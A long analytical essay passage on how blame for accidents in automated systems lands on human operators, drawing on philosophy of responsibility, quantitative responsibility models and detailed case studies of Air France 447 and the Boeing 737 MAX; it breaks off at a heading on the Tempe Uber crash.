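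Feedback seems to matter most. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult questions with an AI assistant over five conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Supervisors of reliable machines are badly placed to benefit from feedback because, although they may get plenty of it, nearly all of it shows that the machine was right.

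Training can expose operators to failures they rarely see on the job. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. According to the column, airlines similarly teach pilots how the various modes work and fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

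Bainbridge also recommended that designers provide alarms for rare events, displays that show the target value beside the actual one, and automation that fails obviously. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should work by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She was sceptical of simpler fixes. An operator who has to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are, and too many flashing lights confuse people, as the alarms did at Three Mile Island.

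A car can also monitor its driver. McWilliams and Ward describe eye-tracking, heart-rate and brain-activity measures that might detect failing attention in time to act, though in 2021 they still treated real-time intervention as a goal for future research.

Automation may also prevent more accidents than weak supervision allows. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that it has improved safety in both airliners and nuclear plants. They mention this in passing and give no figures, but the claim is widely accepted for flying. It doesn't contradict Bainbridge's argument, because a system can be safer overall and still leave its operator with a nearly impossible job.

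Imperfect supervision is also worth having. If the supervisors in the earlier example caught three faults out of four, the system would have one accident every 4,000 hours instead of one every 1,000. But every remaining accident would involve a supervisor who had failed to act. An investigator who read only the accident reports would find human error in all of them and would not see the faults that supervisors had caught.

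## How to tell whether an operator is blamed too much

Elish assumes there is a correct amount of blame for an operator but does not say how to find it. Researchers who restate her idea make the same assumption. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes "excessive responsibility" falling on the nearest operator, and *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes operators as "disproportionately blamed".

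The correct amount of blame could be a share of a fixed total, as under comparative negligence, where a court divides the damages in proportion to what each party contributed. But moral blame does not have to add up to 100%. If two people together push a stranger into a canal, each deserves as much blame as someone who did it alone. An operator can therefore complain that people blame her too much, or that they excuse others who deserve as much blame. Elish's complaint about Three Mile Island is mostly that the public excused others.

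The word "responsible" also causes trouble because its meanings are easy to confuse. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A safety driver is responsible for monitoring the car because that is the job, but it doesn't follow that the driver is morally responsible for a death.

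Showing that an operator helped cause an accident does little to settle how much blame the operator deserves. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the event. By this definition, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the operators' decision to cut back the emergency water were all causes of the accident at Three Mile Island. Failing in a duty does not always show fault either, because the duty may have been unreasonable. Porter and colleagues say that a role's duties should be achievable with the support available, and they call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

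### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually consider a person morally responsible for an action if, and only if, the person had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing (Rudy-Hiller, 2022, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*).

An operator who has authority but no practical way to use it does not meet the control condition. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that people who supervise drone swarms in disasters may end up in this position.

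The knowledge condition requires more than knowing that one is pressing a button. Rudy-Hiller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. To be blameworthy for her fall, John must know that the button will start the treadmill, or make her fall, and he must be aware of the moral significance of what he is doing. By this standard, the Therac-25 operator in Tyler was not to blame for the second dose, because she knew that she was pressing the key to proceed but not that this would give an overdose to a man getting up from the table.

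The crew at Three Mile Island is a harder case. They did not know that the core was losing water, but the Kemeny Commission thought that the falling pressure should have alerted them to a leak. Philosophers disagree about whether "should have known" is enough for blame, and many deny that a person must be aware of what they are doing to be blameworthy. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Fernando Rudy argues that the usual account relies on too narrow an idea of control. He holds that people can be culpable for failing to notice something if they had the capacity and opportunity to notice it.

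An operator's blame depends partly on facts that investigators can check, such as whether other competent people in the same position would have noticed the problem. Operators at Davis-Besse had earlier made a similar mistake, which counts in favour of the crew at Three Mile Island.

A single failure is weak evidence that an operator is careless. Suppose nine operators in ten are careful but still miss a quarter of faults, much as the 747 pilots missed a quarter of their altitude calls, while the tenth is careless and misses three-quarters. Careful operators will then account for three of every four missed faults, so an investigator who infers carelessness from a miss will usually be wrong.

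If most safety drivers looked at their phones, comparing one driver with the others would excuse something that each of them could easily have avoided. It is better to compare an operator with competent people who are trying to do the job well.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who lacked control or knowledge at the moment of an accident may still be to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls responsibility derivative when a person did not meet the conditions for it at the time but did at some suitable earlier time. Philosophers call looking back to that earlier time "tracing." For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer but could have decided not to drink, and a driver who doesn't see a pedestrian because he is looking at his phone chose to pick up the phone. The Tempe safety driver, who police said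 had been streaming a television show, may be an example of derivative responsibility.

Tracing is much weaker when the earlier free choice was accepting a job, though an employer might argue that anyone who agrees to supervise a machine accepts the blame for missing its faults. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2018) discusses the philosopher Manuel Vargas's objection that many apparently good cases of tracing fail the knowledge condition. Timpe replies that tracing is much less problematic when that condition is examined more closely, but the objection still has force against the employer. People who sign a contract to watch a reliable machine for eight hours probably do not know how badly anyone performs that task, unless the employer has told them, whereas people who pick up a phone in a moving car know roughly what could go wrong.

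Tracing may be unnecessary. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* builds on its author's earlier argument that, when a person lacked control, recklessness or negligence can explain the blame instead. On this approach, a driver who streams a show is at fault for taking the risk, and would seem equally at fault on days when nobody steps into the road. This would limit how much extra blame the driver deserves for the crash itself.

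Tracing also leads beyond the operator to the people who design a system and decide how others will run it. They make their choices in advance, usually with time to think and access to records, so they often meet the knowledge condition better than the operator does. Babcock & Wilcox, for example, already had a warning from its own engineer after Davis-Besse.

An investigator who traces an operator's failure to the operator's own earlier choice, such as picking up a phone, and stops there is applying the method selectively. The investigator should also consider the earlier choices of others, but only those who could have foreseen this kind of harm. If a manager could have foreseen it when assigning a tired employee to a night shift, that decision belongs in the account too.

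### When nobody is culpable

Sometimes tracing does not lead to anyone, which leaves a responsibility gap. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the philosopher Andreas Matthias attributed such gaps to systems whose behaviour their operators cannot fully predict. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only one of several problems and distinguish four gaps.

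A culpability gap, the closest to the gap Matthias described, arises when harm has occurred but it would be unfair to blame anyone for it. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot understand or explain to each other why they acted as they did, because a machine shaped their decision in ways they cannot follow. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain their decisions. If software rejects a benefit claim and the official who signed the letter cannot say why, the claimant has no explanation to challenge. A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm, when the people who build or run a system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

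Separating these gaps helps because people often try to fix all of them with blame. An operator may owe an explanation without deserving punishment. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, for example, had done nothing wrong, but her account of what she had typed was essential to finding the machine's fault. Punishing an operator may satisfy a demand for a culprit, but it does not teach designers about their own duties.

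Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no new technical or legal tool could close responsibility gaps on its own, and propose designing whole systems for meaningful human control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) criticises the concept and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second label seems to suit a moral crumple zone, where others expect the operator to control an outcome that the operator can't control.

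### Measuring the operator's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to replace such judgements with a number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in what finally happens comes from the human alone. They define the operator's responsibility as

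Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y1 … Ym, Ya, Ys) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine finally carry out. Y1 to Ym are the information the automation acquired, Ya is its analysis of that information and Ys is the action it selected. H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less, about 0.469 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Entropy is the negative of the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

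The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. A score of 0 means the automation completely determined the action, and a score of 1 means the action was independent of the automation.

If an alert is on half the time, an operator who always follows it scores 0, because the operator's action can be predicted exactly from the alert. An operator who follows it 90% of the time, whether it is on or off, scores about 0.47. Each action is still equally common, so the total uncertainty about the operator's action is 1 bit, and 0.469 bits of it remain after seeing the alert.

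The formula gives this operator 0.47 whether the departures from the alert correct the machine's errors or are decided by rolling a ten-sided die. Someone who ignores the alert and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. Someone who does the opposite of every alert scores 0, because the alert still predicts every action. A safety driver who watches television and never touches the wheel also scores 0. The score measures causal contribution, not merit or fault, so an operator whose job was to intervene can still be at fault with a low score.

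Douer and Meyer designed the measure mainly for comparing systems before anyone uses them, and it is more useful for that. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the operator makes the final decision on every target, but a rational operator's score still falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. An official's promise that a human will stay in charge of such a weapon therefore means little.

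### Comparing the score with people's judgements

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The experimenters varied how well the students could tell the items apart and how accurate the light was, then compared the students' scores with those of an ideal decision-maker.

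| Student's own accuracy | Light's accuracy | Ideal score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The students with low accuracy and a good light contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by obeying the light, so their extra contribution was largely mistakes. Another 30 students repeated this condition and averaged 43%.

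The students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings closely followed the measured scores across the six combinations of student and light in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports the model as a description of how people see their own contribution, but not of how they assign blame, because the questions were about relying on the light and nobody had been harmed.

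Blame was a factor in a demonstration at an Israeli cheese factory, described in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019). An alert told a control-room operator when one of 30 milk containers was empty and ready for washing. About once a month, a faulty sensor reported a full container as empty. If the operator trusted the alert, they pumped detergent into the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Walking to the container to check took 15 minutes and, if the alert was right, cost 750 shekels in lost production.

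The alert was right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time, so even when they doubted an alert, it was right 99.8% of the time. Obeying an alert they doubted therefore cost about 11 shekels on average, while checking it cost about 748. The best policy was always to obey, which gives the operator a score of 0.

Five employees then judged three imaginary incidents. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The factory's control-room operator thought the imaginary operator had little responsibility. The supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all held the imaginary operator fully or almost fully responsible, and the managers said the operator should have consulted the supervisor.

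Douer and colleagues conclude that observers blame operators for rightly trusting a machine. They also say their earlier laboratory study found that people tend to hold others more responsible than themselves, but that study reported similar ratings for both once they were converted to a common scale. They describe the factory responses as anecdotal, which is fair for a sample of five people.

The managers also had a stronger case than a score of 0 suggests. Given the factory's costs, checking an alert is worthwhile when the chance that it is false exceeds about 13%. A full container normally lasts four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is very probably false. The operator may not have known when the container was filled, but the supervisor did. The model averaged this incident with thousands of ordinary alerts, for which obeying was right.

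### Judging a single decision

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) present two measures of an operator's responsibility for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available action, given what the operator knew at the time.

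In their example, a machine reports a signal, such as a fault. The machine's report alone would make a real signal 72% likely, the operator's observation alone would make it 1% likely, and the two combined make it 8% likely. The operator overrides the machine, and the signal turns out to be real. By their measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information, yet the override was completely reasonable. An operator in this position will be wrong 8% of the time without being at fault.

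This comes much closer to a test of excessive blame, because it separates contribution from reasonableness and ignores how things turned out. The exact reasonableness scores are less meaningful, because they fall exponentially with the difference in value between an action and the best one, and so depend on the units. An action one unit worse than the best one scores 37%, but if the units were a tenth of the size, the same action would score almost zero. An investigator also has to know what the operator saw, and how to weigh a death against a delay.

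Neither measure handles well an operator who did nothing while the machine acted. Douer and Meyer assign a human no contribution when the system alone chose and carried out the action. For a safety driver, what the driver could have prevented matters more. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds an agent responsible if a different strategy could have prevented the outcome. It then divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible grouping of the others. In one of its examples, an agent with an 80% chance of stopping an event bears more responsibility than one with a 40% chance. This approach would distinguish a driver who had five seconds to brake from one who had half a second, but it would not show whether the driver ought to have braked.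 *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes another such measure and treats causal responsibility only as a possible prerequisite for blame.

### Does blame keep operators careful?

Some people would object that this search for a correct amount misses the purpose of blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes blame as a form of social control that helps uphold moral standards. On this view, operators who expect to be blamed will pay more attention, so blaming them is worthwhile even when they had little control.

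The argument works for conduct that operators know is dangerous and can choose to avoid, such as using a phone at the wheel. Incentives can also improve checking to some extent, as they did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment when combined with immediate feedback.

The threat of blame cannot deter errors that a person is unable to avoid. It does not make a driver react faster or reveal a fault that no instrument shows. A researcher was already watching the 747 pilots when they missed their calls, so closer scrutiny would probably not have helped much.

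Blame can also make operators too cautious. If the dairy's operators checked every alert they doubted, they would make about 14 trips a day and spend more than three and a half hours away from the control room. Based on the factory's cost figures, they would lose about 10,800 shekels a day in production to save about 165 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. Douer and Meyer similarly note that bank employees who fear the consequences of a wrong decision may become less likely to act on fraud alerts.

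Blame should show the operator a better course of action, and at the dairy it did not. In another of the imaginary incidents, the operator doubted an alert, checked it and found that it was right. Most of the employees thought this was correct, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator who expects blame both for obeying an alert and for checking it cannot learn from that blame how to respond to the next one.

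Managers and designers can often respond to blame more usefully than operators can, for example by replacing a sensor or adding a second one. Anyone who defends blame for its effects therefore has a reason to direct much of it at managers and designers. Even where blaming operators makes them safer, that does not show that they deserve the blame. The safety benefit is a much better argument for a known penalty for using a phone at the wheel, applied whether or not anyone gets hurt, than for blaming one driver for everything that went wrong in a crash.

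## Air France 447 and the pilot as the part that can fail

Under United States law, the pilot in command of an aircraft is "directly responsible" for operating it and has the final authority over how it flies (14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, eCFR). A parallel rule for airlines makes the pilot in command responsible during flight for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and plane (CFR, 2013).

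Elish points out that 14 CFR 91.3 has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have come to do most of the flying. Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The American rule did not apply to a French airliner over international waters, but French courts have spent years considering the same question of how much responsibility the pilots should bear.

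### Lawsuits over autopilots

Autopilots became standard in the 1950s, and the first lawsuits about them soon followed. In the cases Elish and Hwang reviewed, liability mostly stayed with pilots and airlines.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while trying to land in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for giving the pilot bad instructions. The court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence, and had misused other instruments.

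In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), the autopilot malfunctioned while it was on, and the plane's sudden movement injured a passenger. Mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's parts the day before. The passenger sued the airline and lost before a jury, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict. The court required the airline to prove that the accident had a cause nobody could have known about or prevented.

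Manufacturers have occasionally lost in court. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the plane's maker because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it. Such evidence rarely survives a crash. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers, who fight every case and seldom settle.

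This is a small set of cases, and Elish and Hwang call the early ones mixed. Part of the pattern may come from missing proof rather than a preference for blaming people. But missing proof makes it harder to blame the autopilot than the pilot, because the regulations already make the pilot responsible, while a plaintiff who blames the autopilot has to prove a defect in a machine that the crash may have destroyed.

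Accident investigators also tended to blame pilots before autopilots were common. In 1934, both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. The official report listed pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried to use the right fuel tank. The investigators also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the plane into service without establishing how much fuel it used.

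### The certification argument

Elish's explanation for this pattern starts with how regulators approve autopilots. No designer can plan for every situation, so regulators certify autopilots to work only under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, the autopilot may disconnect and leave the pilot to fly. An autopilot that disconnects as specified has not malfunctioned. Elish says that regulators do not certify how well the pilot and the autopilot work together during the handover. If the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

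She supports this with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, which says a plane must remain safe if the pilot takes three seconds to begin correcting an autopilot malfunction after noticing it, or one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that justified these times. The guidance is for a category of smaller aircraft that excludes the A330, so the three-second figure did not apply to Flight 447.

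Whatever that number is, the argument depends on investigators looking for a certified part that broke. They can look for other things, and in this case they did.

### Autopilot and stall protection

Elish's account conflates two kinds of automation on the A330. The autopilot followed the route and held the altitude, and a pilot could switch it off and fly by hand. Separate flight control computers worked whether or not the autopilot was on. They translated the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the surfaces that steer the plane. In their usual mode, called normal law, they also kept the plane within safe limits.

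One of those limits prevented a stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The French air accident investigator, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), led the inquiry into Flight 447. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), an A330 in normal law cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

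In normal law, the flight control computers impose the limits on the pilot, even when the autopilot is off. Elish mistakenly writes that the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's. If the crew had lost only the autopilot, they would have been flying by hand but could not have stalled the plane. They also lost the stall protection, because both systems relied on the same airspeed measurements. A loud alarm signaled the loss of the autopilot, but the loss of protection appeared as text on a screen. The BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may not have fully taken it in, and may have kept believing that the plane could not stall.

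### The last four and a half minutes

An A330 measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, small probes that compare the pressure of the oncoming air with that of the still air around it. As Flight 447 crossed a band of storms at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was at the controls while the co-pilot in the left-hand seat, who had 6,547, monitored.

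At that height, the plane's normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, according to the BEA. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The plane rolls to the right, and the right-seat co-pilot corrects the roll while also pulling the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
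| 2:10:16 | The left-seat co-pilot says they have lost the speeds, then mentions the change in control law. |
| After 2:10:25 | The left-seat co-pilot tells his colleague several times to descend. The nose comes down somewhat, but the plane keeps climbing. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds. It reads 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The right-seat co-pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
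| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The plane reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:37 | The left-seat co-pilot takes control. His colleague takes it back almost immediately, without saying so. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops. The plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
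| About 2:12:17 | The right-seat co-pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| About 2:13:47 | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the plane hits the sea, with its nose still 16 degrees up. |

The flight control computers had rejected the airspeed readings within seconds, and part of their software was designed to detect when several pitot tubes were blocked. But the crew received no message about the airspeed problem. The screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have made the crew fear that they were flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural response to excessive speed.

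The flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display, shows pilots which way to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that the pilots should raise the nose slightly further. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which includes switching the flight director off.

The two sidesticks were not linked, so moving one did not move the other. The BEA says a pilot could not easily see his colleague's stick inputs, and they were flying at night in cloud. The left-seat co-pilot had to work out from the instruments that they were climbing. Elish describes one pilot pushing while the other pulled, about a minute after the trouble began. But the BEA's history of the flight mentions simultaneous inputs only about 40 seconds before impact, so the unlinked sticks probably did more harm by hiding one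 pilot's actions from the other than by letting the pilots work against each other.

The stall warning's design was also misleading. If all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning could not sound. Engineers chose this rule to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. But in a deep stall, the measured speeds can fall that low while the plane is still in the air. The warning on Flight 447 therefore stopped as the stall deepened and returned when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall. At least twice, he reacted to the warning by raising the nose, and it stopped again.

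This is the best-known detail of the accident, but it may not have changed the outcome, because the BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover the plane by then. The false speeds had a less discussed effect earlier, just after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning should have sounded for several seconds, but it was much shorter because some measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. The left-seat co-pilot asked, "What is that?" The plane was still flying normally enough at that point to be saved.

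### The BEA's causes and the headlines

The BEA's investigations do not apportion blame, but its summary of the accident reads much like a list of errors. It names six events, starting with the inconsistent airspeeds. The other five concern the crew: their control inputs destabilised the flight path, they did not connect the loss of indicated speed with the right procedure, they noticed the deviation late and corrected it too little, they did not recognise the approaching stall, and they never diagnosed the stall.

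A second list explains why these things happened. It includes no training in flying by hand at high altitude, no clear display of the airspeed problem, misleading indications from the flight director, poor management of the shock, and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents.

American news reports relied mainly on the first list. In a headline that Elish and Hwang cite, CNN said the pilots had "failed to react swiftly". CNN mentioned the blocked pitot tubes, but didn't say until the second half of the article that the fault was already known. Elish particularly objects to CNN's account of the crew's "total loss of cognitive control". But that phrase is the BEA's own, so CNN reported selectively without inventing the claim.

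AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) and AeroSafety World (2012), both specialist coverage, began with the inconsistent airspeeds rather than the pilots, as did the BEA's own slides. This doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about general news, but it suggests that readers who knew least about flying blamed the pilots more firmly.

Leaving out the known fault in the pitot tubes is a large omission. AP found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002. Airbus and Air France had agreed to replace it, and modified the first plane on May 30, 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing incidents and decided not to make the replacement mandatory.

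The BEA's explanation for the delay supports Elish's argument more strongly than anything in the newspapers. Pilots already had a procedure for losing their airspeed readings, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators relied on the crew as a safety component and considered the risk under control. But the BEA found that crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, and nobody had analysed this beforehand.

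The certification argument applies to more than the autopilot. The pitot tubes met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but that standard did not reflect icing conditions at high altitude. The autopilot disconnected and the flight control computers changed mode as designed, and the stall warning followed its rule. An inquiry that looked only for broken parts could have cleared all of this equipment. The BEA instead examined the assumption that pilots would control the plane, diagnose the problem and find the right page of instructions, and concluded that this assumption had failed.

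### The case against the pilots

The co-pilots can still be faulted for what they did. The plane was in steady cruise when the autopilot disconnected. Its engines responded correctly throughout, and its control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. The pitot tubes cleared within about a minute. The procedure was essentially to set a known pitch and thrust and wait, and both co-pilots had practised a version of it in a simulator during the previous year's training. The BEA says that even without the procedure, the plane would have stayed almost level with hardly any pitch input.

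The right-seat co-pilot instead pulled the nose up sharply, and the plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. When his colleague told him to descend, he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. He pulled back again when the stall warning sounded, although student pilots learn in their first hours to respond by lowering the nose. The BEA finds his first reaction fairly easy to understand, given the shock. It does not say the same of his continued nose-up inputs. It offers several possible explanations for them but does not settle on one.

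Other crews had faced the same failure. The BEA compared reports and statements about seventeen similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many thought the stall warning made no sense. But none of these known incidents had led to a serious departure from the flight path. The co-pilots of Air France 447 failed to identify the problem, as other crews had, but their prolonged climb was unusual. This difference is the strongest reason to assign them some blame.

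The survival of seventeen other crews is weaker evidence than it seems that the Air France 447 pilots were unusually incompetent. If one crew in ten would lose the plane in these conditions, there would still be about a one in six chance that all seventeen survived. The comparison also depends on crews who lived to give statements, and some of them may have faced milder failures.

The BEA's analysis does not support the common criticism that the pilots had minutes in which to recover. Nor does it support Elish, who partly agrees with the critics and writes that recovery was "theoretically easily within reach" while the plane was above 30,000 feet. Nine seconds into the long stall warning, lowering the nose could still have brought the plane back within its limits. Continued nose-up or neutral inputs then made recovery uncertain or even impossible. At around 2:12, when the plane was still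 above 31,000 feet, the BEA thought that only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

The crew therefore had little more than the first minute or so in which to act usefully, and in the first 46 seconds they had to deal with an unexplained alarm, unusually sensitive roll control and a screen of changing messages. Their training had not prepared them well for this. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Having real control only briefly does not remove their responsibility, but it makes four minutes of apparent inaction a poor measure of fault. Even so, the right-seat co-pilot's long climb seems to fall short of competent flying. The failure to diagnose the problem is much weaker evidence against him or his colleague.

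### From acquittal to conviction

French prosecutors could not try the dead pilots. Air France and Airbus stood trial for involuntary manslaughter, and both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. In April 2023 a court acquitted both companies, although Bir (2026) notes that civil liability remained. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed the acquittal and, on November 26, 2025, asked the appeal court to convict.

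The Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on May 21, 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The two fines total about €2,000 for each person killed.

Both courts found that the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether those mistakes caused the crash. According to AFP, the lower court held that nobody could prove they had. This doubt is reasonable if one treats the pilots' actions as a separate event, because a better-trained crew might still have pulled the nose up and lost the plane.

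The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, the companies' faults partly caused the pilots' actions, so those actions did not break the causal link between the faults and the deaths. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and had not properly informed airlines' crews about it. It also found that Air France had failed to provide training and to inform its crews adequately.

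The appeal court gave the better account of how the accident happened, and the BEA's findings on training and information fit it closely. But that account leaves part of the lower court's doubt unanswered, because showing that poor preparation led to the pilots' errors does not prove that good preparation would have prevented them. A news report can give only an outline of how the court dealt with this in its published judgment of more than 400 pages.

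The word "solely" is harder to defend. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but Madec said that the pilots had done all they could and that "nothing can be held against them". Blame does not have to add up to 100%, so the court could have convicted both companies without clearing the right-seat co-pilot of blame for the climb. As a criminal court, it did not need to decide how much he was to blame, because he was not on trial.

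The reversal both supports and complicates Elish's reading. A court has now agreed that the usual story put too much blame on the pilots, and it found serious faults in companies whose equipment had largely worked as designed. The companies' defence also shows that blaming the operator can serve somebody's interests, whatever the reporters intended in 2012. But the decision shows that operators do not inevitably absorb the blame, even in one of her main examples. Her claim was about public perception, mostly in America, and a French judgment seventeen years later cannot show whether that has changed. The case also does not show what would have happened to a surviving pilot.

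The judgment may be overturned. AP reported on the day of the ruling that both companies would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, which could prolong the case for years. A French pilots' union welcomed the conviction. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died in the crash, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but only the companies were on trial.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading, whereas the automation on Flight 447 disconnected when its speed readings disagreed. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

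Boeing's safety analysis still depended on the pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and stop it with an existing procedure. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. Flight 447's crew had also found it hard to pick out one fault among many warnings.

The crews of both 737 MAX flights were given some of the early blame. After a second crash within five months, it was much harder to treat the accidents as unrelated cases of bad flying, and regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. The incidents before Flight 447 had no such effect. Crews had repeatedly failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but they had kept control, so Airbus, Air France and the regulators considered the procedure an adequate safeguard.

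## Safety drivers and car owners: who answers when a partly automated car kills

The pilots of Flight 447 died, so no court had to decide whether to punish them. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, survived, and Arizona prosecutors charged her with a crime but did not charge Uber. In Florida, a civil jury divided responsibility for another death between a Tesla driver and Tesla.

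A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty, without deciding how much anyone else is to blame. The Florida jury, by contrast, had to assign a percentage of the fault to the driver and to the manufacturer.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

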